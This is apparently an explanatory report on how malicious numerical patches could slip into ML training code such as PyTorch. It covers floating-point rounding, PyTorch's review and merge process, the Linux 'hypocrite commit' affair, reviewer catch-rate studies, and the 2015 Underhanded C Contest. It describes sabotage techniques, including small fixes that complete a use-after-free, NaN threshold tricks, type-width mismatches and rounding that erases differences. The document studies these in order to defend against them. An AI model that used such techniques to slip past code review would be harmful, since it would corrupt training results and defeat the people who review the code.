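# Detecting subtle malicious changes in numerical and GPU kernel code during review

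## How training code computes, and what a malicious numerical patch would change

A malicious numerical patch is a change to the software that trains machine-learning models. It looks like a bug fix or an optimisation, but its author wrote it to make training compute wrong results. It might alter a derivative formula, a random-number generator, the precision of a sum, or the code that combines results from many processors. The program still runs without crashing and produces plausible numbers.

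No confirmed case of a malicious numerical patch in a major training framework appears to be public. What is known about catching one comes from an experiment in which researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), honest bugs that went unnoticed in machine-learning libraries, measurements of testing and proof tools, and attacks on other numerical software. The basic difficulty is that correct training code does not always give identical numbers. Computers round, so two correct programs that add the same figures in a different order often differ in the last digits. A test has to allow for these differences, and the effect of a malicious change may be small enough to pass.

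### One training step

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. A model with a single parameter w can illustrate one step. It predicts w·x from an input x, and the training data has two examples: x = 2 with the right answer 4, and x = 1 with the right answer 2, so the best value of w is 2. Suppose training starts from w = 1, and two GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most of this arithmetic) take one example each.

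In the forward pass, the two GPUs compute their predictions, 2 and 1. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With squared error, it is 4 on the first GPU and 1 on the second. The backward pass then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter w changes. The gradient here is 2x(wx − y), where y is the right answer, so the GPUs get −8 and −2. They exchange these values and average them to −5, so that both copies of the model change w by the same amount. The optimiser then multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.01, w goes from 1 to 1.05 and the average loss falls from 2.5 to about 2.26. Then the next step begins.

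A language model goes through the same stages with billions of parameters. It predicts a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass works from the last layer to the first, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. Training code has to average the loss correctly when the tokens are split across GPUs. If one GPU holds 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another holds 30 tokens with an average loss of 1, the mean over all the tokens is (20 + 30)/40 = 1.25. The mean of the two averages is 1.5, which gives the 10 tokens too much weight. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to validate training runs, and one of its checks recomputes this division. The same check recomputes the optimiser's update, because each group of parameters has its own learning rate and its own weight decay, a steady pull towards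 zero. An error in the division or the update changes what the model learns without stopping the run.

Training code runs on several layers of software. A framework such as PyTorch contains the operators (matrix multiplication and hundreds of others), the derivative formula for each, the random-number generators and the optimisers. Its autograd component records which operators ran in the forward pass, then goes through that record in reverse to compute gradients. Its dispatcher picks the version of each operator that fits the hardware. A compiler can merge several operators into one faster program. In PyTorch, the user turns this on with torch.compile, and a component called Inductor generates the code.

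The graphics processor ultimately runs a GPU kernel, a function that thousands of threads run at once. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which threads work in blocks of 128 to 1,024, each block computes one tile of the output, and the threads in a block share a small, fast memory. Where one thread needs a number that another thread writes, the programmer has to place a barrier, a point at which threads wait for each other. Without it, the result can depend on which thread runs first.

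A communication library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, moves numbers between GPUs through collectives, operations in which many processors combine or exchange data. An all-reduce, for example, sums the gradients and leaves the total on every GPU. When a model is too large for one GPU, each GPU can keep only a slice of the parameters. According to PyTorch's developer log, its FSDP2 tool then uses another collective, an all-gather, to fetch each layer's full parameters during the forward pass.

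Large training runs add a layer of frameworks, such as Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan, that split a model and its data across many GPUs. Different teams write these pieces and release them on their own schedules, as Wen and colleagues point out, so no single review covers everything a training job runs. The same paper cites a study of dependency bugs in deep-learning software in which half the bugs surfaced in a different package from the one that introduced them, so someone investigating a strange training result may well start in the wrong repository.

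### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Computers hold most of these quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that holds its significant digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give finer steps. Training mostly uses these formats:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest finite value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
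|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.0078 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

Small formats save memory and time but lose information. In bf16, adding an update of 0.001 to a parameter of 1 leaves the parameter at 1, because the next number bf16 can represent is too far away. Engineers deal with this by using mixed precision, in which the fast multiplications take inputs in fp16, bf16 or fp8, while more sensitive quantities, typically including a master copy of the parameters, stay in fp32. With fp16, the framework usually multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. Without this scaling, any gradient smaller than about 0.00000003 would round to zero.

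Accumulation precision is the format of a sum's running total, which can differ from the format of its inputs. It matters a great deal in long sums. Adding up 4,096 ones gives 4,096 in fp32, but the total stops at 2,048 in fp16 and at 256 in bf16. Beyond those points, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so each further 1 is lost to rounding.

For the same reason the order of addition changes the result. Take the fp16 numbers 2,048, 1 and 1:

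- (2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048
- 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

The exact answer is 2,050, but both calculations follow the standard, which requires rounding after every addition. Because of this rounding, floating-point addition is non-associative. A larger format makes the effect rarer but doesn't remove it. In fp32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

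GPU code constantly reorders sums, because much of its speed comes from splitting long sums among threads. Driscoll and colleagues observe that an optimised GPU kernel almost never matches its reference implementation (a trusted, usually slower version of the same computation) bit for bit. Their example is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive proportions that add up to 1. Each output is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to every score.

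A plain version of softmax computes all the exponentials, adds them up and divides each by the sum. The version in FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of the attention step in language models, goes through the scores one at a time. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum, d, of exponentials measured relative to m. When it reaches a larger score, m′, it multiplies d by e^(m − m′) to put the old sum on the new scale, then adds the new term. For the scores 1 and 3, d is 1 after the first score and e⁻² + 1, or about 1.135, after the second. The output for the second score is 1/1.135, or about 0.881. The plain version computes 20.09/22.80, which is also about 0.881. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but their floating-point results can differ in the last digits.

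Sometimes the plain and optimised versions differ by much more, and the optimised version is the better one. With a score of 100, the plain version has to compute e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for fp32, so the calculation breaks down. The FlashAttention version never computes that number. Reviewers therefore can't tell whether a patch is sound just from how far its output differs from the reference. Tests normally accept small differences as rounding, but Driscoll and colleagues warn that an optimisation that wrongly omits clipping (capping extreme values) may look acceptable on some test inputs and still lower the model's accuracy.

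### What counts as a malicious numerical patch

A malicious numerical patch is a code change that its author presents as harmless or useful but intends to make training compute something other than what it should. It is hard to define what training should compute. For most operators, the natural standard is the mathematical function, and both softmax programs are correct by that standard. Requiring bit-identical output would not work, because honest optimisations fail that test.

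Code should compute the right mathematical function with reasonable accuracy. A patch that moves a running total from fp32 to bf16 leaves the formula unchanged, but the total gets stuck at 256. Random number code should also produce the right distribution, with independent draws where the algorithm assumes independence. A collective should produce the defined result on every processor, which Wen and colleagues test using inputs whose correct answer they can work out in advance.

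Such a patch differs only in intent from a silent correctness bug, which is an unintended fault that gives wrong results without a crash, error or warning. The same line of code could be either. Records of accidental bugs are therefore useful evidence about malicious ones, although an attacker, unlike an honest programmer, can choose a bug because it is hard to find.

Three other threats can look similar from the outside:

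- A patch that opens a security hole gives someone access to a machine or its data, for instance by letting an outsider run commands. The model's arithmetic may be perfect. Scanners that look for memory errors or leaked passwords would usually find nothing wrong with an incorrect derivative.
- Poisoned training data leaves the code correct. The model learns faithfully from examples that somebody tampered with, and comparing the code with a reference implementation shows no difference.
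- Faulty hardware returns wrong answers from correct code and correct data. The errors tend to stay with one chip, so a rerun on another machine can expose them. A patch reaches every machine that installs the new version, and a rerun elsewhere would repeat the fault.

A malicious numerical patch could change four things:

- gradients, where a wrong derivative or a wrong scale could make some parameters learn too slowly, too fast or in the wrong direction;
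- randomness, which could affect the order in which the model sees its examples, the values its parameters start from, and any technique that relies on noise;
- precision, where too few digits could wipe out small updates or let rounding errors pile up over long sums;
- communication between processors, where an error could drop or double-count part of the data, or let copies of the model drift apart.

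These overlap, since a faulty average across GPUs is a communication fault that produces a wrong gradient, and a sum in too small a number format can also produce one. The effect on the run may also be mild. If the one-parameter model above received half its proper gradient, w would move to 1.025 instead of 1.05. The average loss would still fall, to about 2.38 instead of 2.26, and w would still approach 2, but more slowly.

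### The path of a patch into PyTorch

PyTorch develops its code in public on GitHub. To propose a change, a contributor opens a pull request, which others can read, test and comment on. According to PyTorch's *Typical Pull Request Workflow* (2023), a member of the team labels the pull request, checks that it is valid and assigns reviewers within two US business days. Automated tests run on the proposed code, although a first-time contributor may need a reviewer's permission to run them. Reviewers can ask for changes, and one approving review is enough for the pull request to proceed unless a reviewer or maintainer says otherwise.

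The part of the code a patch touches determines who reviews it. Under PyTorch's governance documents, contributors propose changes, module maintainers run the individual parts of the project, and core maintainers oversee them. An older copy of the PyTorch maintainer list has separate groups for autograd, for compilers, and for probability distributions and random numbers. A change to a derivative and a change to a random-number generator would normally go to different people, each of whom knows the area. Contributors can become maintainers. For the module that covers building and automated testing, a candidate needs at least six commits (merged changes), one of them in the last six months, at least three more votes for than against among current maintainers, and no objections (PyTorch, 2026). If a module has fewer than three maintainers, all of them must support the candidate.

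After approval, either the contributor or a reviewer can start the merge with a command to a bot. The bot runs a larger set of tests, which takes another six to eight hours, and normally stops the merge if any of them fails. But a forum thread, *About PyTorch CI*, explains that the bot takes account of failures that were in the main code before the patch. Another, *Why use PyTorchBot?*, mentions that developers can force a merge and explain why a failing test does not matter.

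Edward Yang, a PyTorch developer, built a tool that uses the AI model Claude to guide approved pull requests through testing (*mergedog*, Yang 2026). One request had seven failures. Three were network timeouts during test machine setup, one was a distributed training test that ran past 30 minutes, and three came from a test that was already failing intermittently elsewhere. Claude judged all seven unrelated to the patch, Yang agreed, and he forced the merge. That seems sensible, and a project of this size could hardly run without such decisions. But it means that a failing test does not automatically block a patch, because a person, who may be in a hurry, can decide that the failure is unrelated.

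Reviewers have limited time. PyTorch 2.14 contains 2,995 commits from 487 contributors since the previous version (PyTorch, 2026). Many pull requests now come from AI coding agents, and Yang (2026), in *PyTorch's playbook for AI coding, as of May 2026*, describes human review as the bottleneck. The project does not accept unreviewed AI-generated code into its main repository. Yang also asks authors to keep cosmetic edits separate from changes in behaviour, which should make an odd line of arithmetic easier to spot.

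The playbook also lists tools the team planned to build. One would automatically approve low-risk changes, but only from maintainers who already have approval rights over the affected files. Another would hold a change until the code's owner had a chance to review it, with a time limit so that an absent owner could not block changes indefinitely. A third would have an AI model check each change against a list of criteria. Yang's examples include ownership mistakes, new public functions and needless waits between processors. None of these examples concerns numerical correctness, though each subsystem could write its own criteria.

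Reviewers also have to decide what to do with a suspicion. In a later post on the PyTorch developer log, Yang considers a reviewer who sees a possible problem in a few lines of code but cannot tell whether it can ever occur in practice. Yang writes that whether the reviewer should block the change depends on the situation. Doubts about numerical code will often be like this, because what a line does may depend on tensor sizes, number formats and hardware that the reviewer cannot see in the patch.

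Once the change is in the main code, the PyTorch team runs further tests with other libraries, such as the image library torchvision, and may revert the change if these fail. If it does, a bot notifies the author, and PyTorch recommends that the author submit a new version and alert the original reviewers. A change that alters results without failing any test stays in until somebody notices.

Most users get the change with the next release. For version 2.14, PyTorch (2026) set a deadline of 7 August 2026 for all changes, planned to create a release branch for final testing in the week of 10 August, and scheduled the release for 2 September. Between full releases, the project also publishes smaller patch releases with stricter rules. For version 2.12.1, it accepted low-risk, critical fixes for silent correctness problems, but refused numerical or performance changes unless they repaired something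 the previous version had broken. The deadline for proposing fixes was 12 June, and the planned release date was 17 June. An optimisation therefore has to wait for the next full release, while a correctness fix can reach users much sooner.

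## What the 2021 Linux kernel experiment showed about reviewers

A malicious numerical patch needs at least one reviewer's approval to enter PyTorch, so it matters how often reviewers stop code that is flawed on purpose. The best-known attempt to test this was on the Linux kernel. In August 2020, the doctoral student Qiushi Wu and the professor Kangjie Lu, both at the University of Minnesota, used false names to send kernel developers several small patches, some of which contained serious memory bugs. They concluded in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* that an outsider could realistically plant such bugs in the kernel.

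The researchers' own patches are poor evidence of how well reviewers catch subtle faults, because developers accepted none of the flawed ones. But the paper's study of past accidental bugs, which attracted far less attention, suggests that maintainers miss a large share of hard-to-see faults.

### How a hypocrite commit works

Wu and Lu use the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that fixes a minor fault and, in doing so, completes the conditions for a much worse one. They count a patch as small if it changes fewer than 30 lines and adds no features. A serious fault often needs several conditions in different parts of a program, and some of them may already exist. The attacker looks for a place where one condition is missing and writes a plausible fix that supplies it.

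The paper concentrates on a memory error called use-after-free. A C program allocates a block of memory, uses it, and then frees it so that other code can use it. If the program uses the block after freeing it, the block may already hold other data, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the machine. The error has three conditions: some code frees the block, some code uses it, and the use comes after the free.

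In one of the paper's three cases, a function allocates a block of memory that the calling code can also reach under another name. The function then requests a second block. If that request fails, it returns an error without freeing the first block, which an automated tool had reported as a memory leak (memory that a program never gives back). The patch adds one line that frees the first block before the function returns. This looks like routine cleanup, but the calling code goes on to use the block after it has been freed. A correct fix would free the block later, in the calling code. All three patches changed fewer than five lines.

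Honest programmers also introduce vulnerabilities through small patches. Wu and Lu describe a one-line kernel patch that appeared to fix an error-handling routine but created a use-after-free, which stayed in the kernel for five years. They collected 138 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that came from small patches. Kernel maintainers had written 37.3% of those patches.

Opportunities also seem plentiful. The researchers' search tools flagged 921 places where an attacker might add a free and 4,657 where they might add a use. One researcher looked through 100 of each by hand and had three patches ready within a week. The flagged places are only candidates, though, and one of the three patches turned out to be harmless.

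### What happened to the patches

In December 2020, after criticism of the project had begun, Wu and Lu described the experiment's safeguards in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020). They emailed a flawed patch and waited for a maintainer to reply that it looked good. Then they immediately pointed out the bug, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct version. They wrote that in all three cases maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead with the flawed patch. Most readers would take this to mean that maintainers had approved three flawed patches.

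The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which includes senior kernel developers, reported on the affair on 5 May 2021. Its timeline, which Machek (2021) quotes in a reply on the kernel mailing list, lists five patches from August 2020. *Retour sur l’affaire des « patchs hypocrites » de l’Université du Minnesota* (gouttegd, 2022) traces what happened to each. Two of the patches concern a reference count, the kernel's tally of how many parts of the system still need an object. When the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the object.

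| Date sent | Name used | Stated purpose | Response | Flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | Developers ignored it | Not part of the study |
| 9 August | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | A developer rejected it the next day because there was no leak to fix | Yes |
| 20 August | George Acosta | Fix a reference count | A developer rejected it the same day: the problem was real but the fix was wrong | Yes |
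| 20 August | George Acosta | Log an error message | A maintainer accepted it a week later | No |
| 21 August | James Bond | Fix a reference count | A developer suggested a better approach a week later, and the sender said the patch was unnecessary | Yes |

The board's timeline listed all five patches as hypocrite commits. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), only the four from 9 August onwards belonged to the study, and one of those was valid. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper, made its own check and also found one unrelated patch, one valid patch that developers accepted, and three buggy patches that they did not accept (IEEE S&P, 2021). It called the paper's description of the experiment ambiguous and in some cases misleading, and concluded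 that the experiments did not convincingly support the main claims. gouttegd calls the paper fraudulent, a word the conference did not use.

A user of the forum Hacker News matched the paper's three cases to specific emails. The memory-leak patch described above is the one from 9 August. Wu and Lu had expected maintainers to trust the leak report because it came from a well-known tool, but the developer who read the patch disagreed that there was a leak. The error-message case is the Acosta patch, the only one that a maintainer accepted. Wu and Lu believed that it would make the kernel read an object that other code might already have freed. They were wrong, and the patch worked as described, so it was evidently hard even for people trying to break a large program to work out what a few lines do inside it.

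So none of the three flawed patches succeeded. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how well reviewers detect hidden faults. Derek Jones, on the blog *The Shape of Code*, objects that three patches are too few for meaningful statistics. Even if half of all such patches got past review, three out of three would still fail about one time in eight. IEEE S&P also notes that the reasons for the rejections were not necessarily related to the planted bugs. The developer who turned down the 9 August patch only had to see that it fixed nothing. Checking whether a patch fixes anything can stop a bad one without anyone noticing the planted bug, but it would not stop a bad patch that also repairs a real fault.

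### The re-review and the withdrawal

The affair became widely known in April 2021, when another doctoral student in Lu's group sent the kernel developers a batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, thought they were another experiment. He banned contributions from the whole University of Minnesota and listed 190 earlier patches for possible removal. The researchers replied in the university's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that the April patches came from a separate project to find bugs introduced by other people's patches. The university later confirmed that the group had sent the April patches in good faith.

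By then developers could not assume that anything from the university was sound, and they set about checking all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the board's breakdown of 435 commits:

- 349 were correct;
- 39 were incorrect and still needed fixing;
- 25 had faults that later commits had already fixed;
- 12 no longer mattered;
- 9 dated from before the research group existed;
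- 1 came out at its author's request.

The re-review took about two weeks and involved 85 reviewers, according to a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). In another comment there, the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o explains that Kroah-Hartman dropped a planned removal if a developer found the original patch valid. If the patch was wrong, Kroah-Hartman kept the removal, and developers added a proper fix where the code needed one. The board member Kees Cook (2021) distinguished the patches with intentional flaws from those with unintentional ones. The faulty commits in the re-review were all honest mistakes, as developers had never accepted the deliberately flawed patches into the kernel. If one had got in, a search for the university's email addresses would have missed it, because the researchers had used Gmail accounts under false names.

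Wu and Lu had already withdrawn the paper on 26 April. In their letter to the conference, Wu and Lu (2021) wrote that they withdrew it because they had studied kernel developers, and taken up their time, without the developers' knowledge or permission. They also did not want other researchers to copy the method. The letter does not mention what happened to the patches. IEEE S&P had been preparing to vote on whether to retract the paper on both ethical and technical grounds.

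The dispute over consent had started in November 2020, when Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter. In it, the researchers claimed to have introduced several exploitable bugs into the latest kernel, though in the paper they concede that the bugs may not be exploitable. Four outside researchers asked the conference to reconsider. Two of them, Linderud and Torres-Arias, are listed as signatories of a letter warning that automated tools might copy a flawed commit into other versions of the kernel without also copying the later fix. Wu and Lu answered that they had studied a process rather than people. The university's ethics board agreed, but only after the experiment was over. IEEE S&P later found that the board had received too little detail about what the researchers had done.

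Code review is difficult to measure because reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested. According to gouttegd, the researchers said in their open letter that they had not asked permission because doing so would have put the maintainers on guard. IEEE S&P responded that a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project would have given results at least as good with much less potential for harm. The same objection would apply to testing PyTorch's reviewers without warning.

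### Catch rates from past bugs

The paper's other body of evidence did not involve sending anything to anyone. Wu and Lu gathered use-after-free bugs from the kernel's history between January 2015 and August 2020 and sorted them into those that maintainers had stopped during review and those that had got into the code. They then calculated

catch rate = N_C / (N_C + N_E),

where N_C is the number of bugs that maintainers caught and N_E is the number that evaded them. They did this for use-after-free bugs in general, as a baseline, and for bugs with particular features that make them hard to see:

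| Feature of the bug | What it means | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Use-after-free bugs in general | 56.6% |
| Error paths | The fault is in code that runs only after something has failed | 42.0% |
| Aliases | Two names refer to the same memory | 38.4% |
| Implicit release | A function frees memory although its name does not suggest it | 36.3% |
| Concurrency | Pieces of code run at the same time, in an order nobody can predict | 19.4% |

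For indirect calls, where the program decides only while running which function to call, they had just nine cases, of which maintainers caught five.

The 56.6% figure is the share of accidental bugs that maintainers caught. It doesn't measure how many of Wu and Lu's own patches maintainers let through or stopped, because none of these percentages come from the August 2020 experiment.

Wu and Lu regard the catch rates as upper bounds because some of the bugs that got through are still unknown. If maintainers caught 60 bugs and missed 40 that were found later, the formula gives 60%. If another 50 remain undiscovered in the code, the true rate is 60/150, or 40%. This reasoning holds as long as the researchers found every bug that maintainers stopped. Any they overlooked in old email threads would raise the true rate.

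The baseline may also overstate how often reviewers catch bugs. When Wu and Lu compared how long different bugs had survived in the kernel, their baseline left out bugs found by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs). If the 56.6% comes from the same selection, it leaves out some of the bugs that reviewers missed. Outsiders can't check, because the paper doesn't list the bugs and gives no counts except for the nine indirect calls. gouttegd thinks the retrospective study could have made a good paper by itself, but doubts the figures because Wu and Lu misdescribed their experiment.

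The survival times give some support to the low figure for concurrency, since concurrency bugs stayed in the kernel longest. Error-path bugs came next, even though maintainers caught more of them than of the other difficult kinds. This may be because a careful reader can spot a fault in error-handling code, but if nobody does, the code runs so rarely that the bug can remain for years.

gouttegd offers another estimate, based on a slightly longer list of re-reviewed commits in the board's report. Of 442 accepted commits, 78 had introduced some problem, or about 18%, and gouttegd infers that maintainers had kept bugs out in 82% of cases. That is a different quantity from a catch rate. It shows how many accepted patches were faulty, whereas a catch rate also needs the number of faulty patches that maintainers turned away. If the Minnesota group had sent only good patches apart from those 78,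 the maintainers' catch rate would have been zero, and the 18% would be the same.

### How far this carries over to training code

Training code has counterparts for all these features. Concurrency is the most obvious, since GPU threads that share memory depend on correctly placed barriers. Some numerical code, like an error path, runs only in unusual circumstances, such as with a rare number format or a particular GPU model. Under mixed precision, PyTorch can convert numbers between formats automatically, so a reviewer may not be able to tell from a line of code what precision it runs at, much as they may not be able to tell from a function's name that it frees memory. Two tensors (the arrays of numbers that operators work on) can share memory, so changing one also changes the other. The dispatcher picks the version of an operator while the program runs, so a reviewer reading a call may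 not know which code it will reach.

The idea of a fault that needs one more condition to cause harm also applies to numerical and GPU kernel code. For example, the plain version of softmax is safe only while other code keeps its scores small, and a reviewer who sees only the changed lines may not know whether the scores stay small.

Numerical faults with these features are therefore likely to be harder to spot than those without. The percentages do not carry over to numerical faults, because they come from one kind of memory bug in one project, and Wu and Lu's attacker can send only small fixes. A corrected derivative formula might be a small fix, but a new GPU kernel may run to hundreds of lines. Their attacker is also a stranger with a throwaway email address, whereas the person behind the 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz had first become a trusted maintainer.

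The biggest difference between the Linux kernel and numerical code is in what counts as a bug. Accessing freed memory is always a bug, while a small numerical difference can be acceptable rounding error. Tools called sanitizers detect memory errors as a program runs, and Wu and Lu recommend combining them with fuzzing because together they can identify memory bugs precisely. There is often no equivalent for small numerical errors. A sanitizer won't flag a gradient that is 1% too small, since every memory access is legal and the output is an ordinary number. Detecting the error requires knowing what the gradient should have been.

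Numerical code is easier to check than kernel code in other respects. Wu and Lu point out that drivers, the code that operates particular devices, made up 62% of the kernel at the time, and that testing a driver is difficult without the device. Fuzzers also rarely reach error-handling code. A tester can usually call a mathematical operator directly with any chosen input, and many operators have a slower reference implementation to compare against. A reviewer can also ask a patch's author to demonstrate the bug they claim to fix or measure the speed-up they claim. Kernel developers stopped the 9 August patch by making a similar request.

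Wu and Lu's formula would probably be less reliable for a training framework than it was for Linux, because it counts a missed bug only after someone finds it. Kernel bugs tend to be found eventually, since they crash machines and since companies and volunteers constantly run tools that search for them. A numerical bug that makes a model slightly worse may never be found, and each undiscovered bug makes the reviewers' record look better than it is.

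## How often human and AI reviewers find faults in a patch

Researchers can avoid the problem of undiscovered bugs by planting a fault in code and counting how many programmers report it. In two such experiments, between 3% and 68% of reviewers found a planted security fault on their first reading. The share depended on the fault and on what the researchers had told the reviewers to look for.

### Experiments with planted faults

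Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, recruited 146 people online, most of whom worked in software, and asked each to review one of two versions of about 140 lines of Java that managed employees' holidays. Both versions accepted user input without checking it. In the first, the input went straight into a database command, so a user could type in commands of their own. This is a textbook attack called SQL injection. In the second, a user could gain by entering a negative number where only a positive one made sense. Reviewers found the SQL injection fault in 52 of 80 reviews (65%) and the negative number fault in 14 of 66 (21%).

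Participants did not know at this stage that the study was about security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number, but 60 still missed the vulnerability.

The code also contained an ordinary bug, a mistake in handling an unusual case, which the researchers had planted to see whether participants were taking the task seriously. Only 76 of the 146 (52%) found it, although reviewers normally look for bugs of this sort. Several people who missed the unchecked number later said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

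The two security faults had the same cause, but people who spotted the SQL injection often said they had seen it before. Some faults in GPU code may be familiar in the same way. A programmer who has written many GPU kernels will probably notice a missing barrier between threads. A derivative that is too small by a constant factor has no recognizable pattern, so the reviewer has to work out the right formula to notice the error.

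Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions help reviewers find security faults. They gave 150 people 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code had two faults. It could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break. Some participants received no instructions about security, some were told to look for security problems, and some were told to look for them and were also given a checklist.

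| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe reviewers with security instructions as eight times more likely to find a fault. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of faults found for each one missed. The detection rate was about 4.5 times as high with instructions. Reviewers without instructions found 8 of a possible 66 faults (33 people, two faults each), or 12%, and those with instructions found 127 of 234, or 54%.

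The checklists made no significant difference, even though both had items that pointed to the two faults. The improvement came from asking reviewers to think about security. Many of those who weren't asked said they had concentrated on other things, such as code structure, and a few thought security was somebody else's job. Knowledge also helped. The only reviewer in this group who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that regularly warned its staff about such leaks. Reviewers who spent longer on the code found this fault more often, and those with longer interruptions found it less often.

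PyTorch's reviewers might do better than these volunteers, who were reading unfamiliar code. Two security engineers who piloted the 2022 task each found both faults. But the researchers chose faults that a careful reader could recognise, and nobody had written the code to mislead. Asking a reviewer specifically to check the arithmetic would probably help with numerical patches, provided the reviewer knows enough mathematics.

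### Caught and missed faults in Chromium OS

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied real reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's ChromeOS. They searched the records of 404,878 reviews for words related to security and confirmed by hand that reviewers had pointed out a security fault in 516 of them. They also took known security faults from the project's bug tracker and traced them back to 374 reviews that had let them through. The two groups contained very different faults:

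| Type of fault | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be unsafe | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Poor synchronisation between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Wrong conversion between data types | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

These shares are useful mainly for comparing one type of fault with another. They are not catch rates for the project, because the caught and missed faults come from separate searches, and neither search includes faults that nobody noticed.

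Even that comparison has limits. Chromium OS reviewers seem to have been good at spotting synchronisation faults and poor at spotting the use of a resource after its release, whereas the Linux catch rates show the opposite pattern. This may be partly because the Linux concurrency figure covers only use-after-free bugs. When such a bug depends on timing, it may involve several distant parts of a program, which can make it harder to spot than a forgotten lock that is obvious from a few lines.

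Paul and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own data. Reviewers tended to catch faults they could recognise from a few lines and to miss those they could find only by running the code or understanding much more of it. The 79% for incorrect calculations is less encouraging for numerical code than it looks, because that category consists of faults such as miscalculated memory sizes and division by zero, which a reviewer can often see without knowing what the whole program is for. Type conversions are closer to a change of precision in training code, because their effect depends on which values are converted. Reviewers missed 16 of the 17 type-conversion faults, though 17 is a small number.

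In the same study, reviewers were less likely to catch a fault when the patch changed files in many directories. They were more likely to catch it if they had often reviewed the same file before, if the review took longer, or if the patch was a bug fix. Adding more reviewers made no significant difference. People who had done more reviews in total missed more faults, perhaps because they were busier or got harder patches.

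The result for bug fixes is mildly reassuring because Wu and Lu's attack relied on small fixes. However, the faults in Chromium OS were apparently accidental, whereas an attacker would try to make the fix look right.

### The Underhanded C Contest

None of these studies gave reviewers deliberately altered training code. The closest public exercise is probably the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers wrote honest-looking numerical code that could be made to give a wrong answer. The winner, Åkesson, writes in *Faking Fissile Material* that the aim is to write a program that would pass a code review and whose hidden behaviour its author could explain away as a bug.

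The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the contest that year and helped design the task. In the task's scenario, two countries have agreed to dismantle their nuclear warheads, and inspectors need to confirm that each warhead is real. Neither country wants to reveal its designs, so a program compares the warhead's gamma-ray spectrum with a trusted reference and reports only whether they match. Entrants had to write a comparison that normally worked but would accept a fake under conditions the inspected country could arrange.

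In *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (XcottCraver, 2016), contest founder Scott Craver reports that about a third of the more than 40 entries used the same trick. It relies on NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Testing whether NaN is below a threshold returns false, so a program that rejects a warhead only when its score is below the threshold will accept one with a score of NaN. Most of these entries did not make the short list. C programmers are wary of division without a check for zero, and some entries needed far-fetched conditions to produce a NaN.

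Åkesson's entry was about 60 lines long and used a standard method for comparing spectra. Two of its files used the same name for a number type, but the type was 64-bit in one file and 32-bit in the other, so one part of the program misread the numbers it received from another. As a result, the comparison ignored half of the spectrum and understated the differences in the rest. Each file looked correct by itself. Craver writes that if a reader misses the mismatch, nothing else in the code looks suspicious.

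One runner-up used the rounding effect that makes a bf16 total stop at 256. The program added the differences between two spectra and then subtracted the largest, supposedly to discard an outlier. If one difference was enormous, the smaller ones were lost to rounding, and the subtraction left zero. The judges thought a real spectrum was unlikely to contain such an extreme value.

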